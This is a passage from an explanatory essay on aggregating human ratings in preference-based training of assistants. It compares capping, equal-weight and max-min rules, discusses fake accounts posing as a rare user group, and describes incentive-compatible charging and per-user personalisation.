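Remedies that protect the majority from a few raters work against remedies that protect a few users from the majority. In the earlier example, 95 people rated the detailed answer +1 and five rated it −100. The assistant should stop giving detailed answers if the five are sincere, but not if they exaggerated and its true value to them is −1. The table shows the result of applying different rules to these ratings.

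| Rule | Score | Detailed answers | If the five are sincere | If the five exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap each rating at one point either way | +0.9 | Continue | Wrong | Right |
| Give both groups equal weight | −49.5 | Stop | Right | Wrong |
| Follow the worst-off group | −100 | Stop | Right | Wrong |
| Cap ratings, then give both groups equal weight | 0 | Undecided | – | – |

Any rule that uses only the ratings must be wrong in one of the two cases. Combining a cap with equal weights doesn't help, because it cancels the majority's greater numbers as well as the minority's stronger feelings.

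Giving rare groups extra weight also gives people a reason to pretend to belong to one. Among the 10,000 users, inverse-frequency weighting gives each member of the group of 10 as much weight as 949 typical users. Ten fake accounts that consistently made the same strange choices could look like a new user type and, if all groups had equal weight, gain a large influence over the result. With max-min training, they might determine it entirely. A developer can make this harder by fixing the list of groups in advance and checking who belongs to them, but then the system misses any real minority that nobody anticipated.

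Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising the average, preventing manipulation and limiting the harm to any participant are different ways of choosing from the same set of possible effects on people. A developer who pursues one of these goals may therefore have to give up some of another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that pooled training also follows a rule for combining preferences but leaves it implicit, while methods such as max-min training make it more explicit.

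A developer can make lying unprofitable instead of limiting everyone's influence. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, have raters divide probability among the answers to show how strongly they favour each one. Borrowing from auction theory, they charge each rater an amount that makes honesty her best strategy, so raters with sincere strong opinions can keep their influence. This could work with paid raters, whose pay a developer can adjust. Ordinary users, however, might respond to a charge by not rating at all, and a rare group provides too little feedback to spare any.

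The conflict is less severe when the system can treat users differently. If a request for brief answers affects only the person who made it, an impostor can't change the answers other people get, so the developer has little reason to limit anyone's influence. This doesn't help a user whose approval is easy to game, because the system still learns from that approval. Impostors could also affect other users again if the developer later pools everyone's conversations to train the next model.
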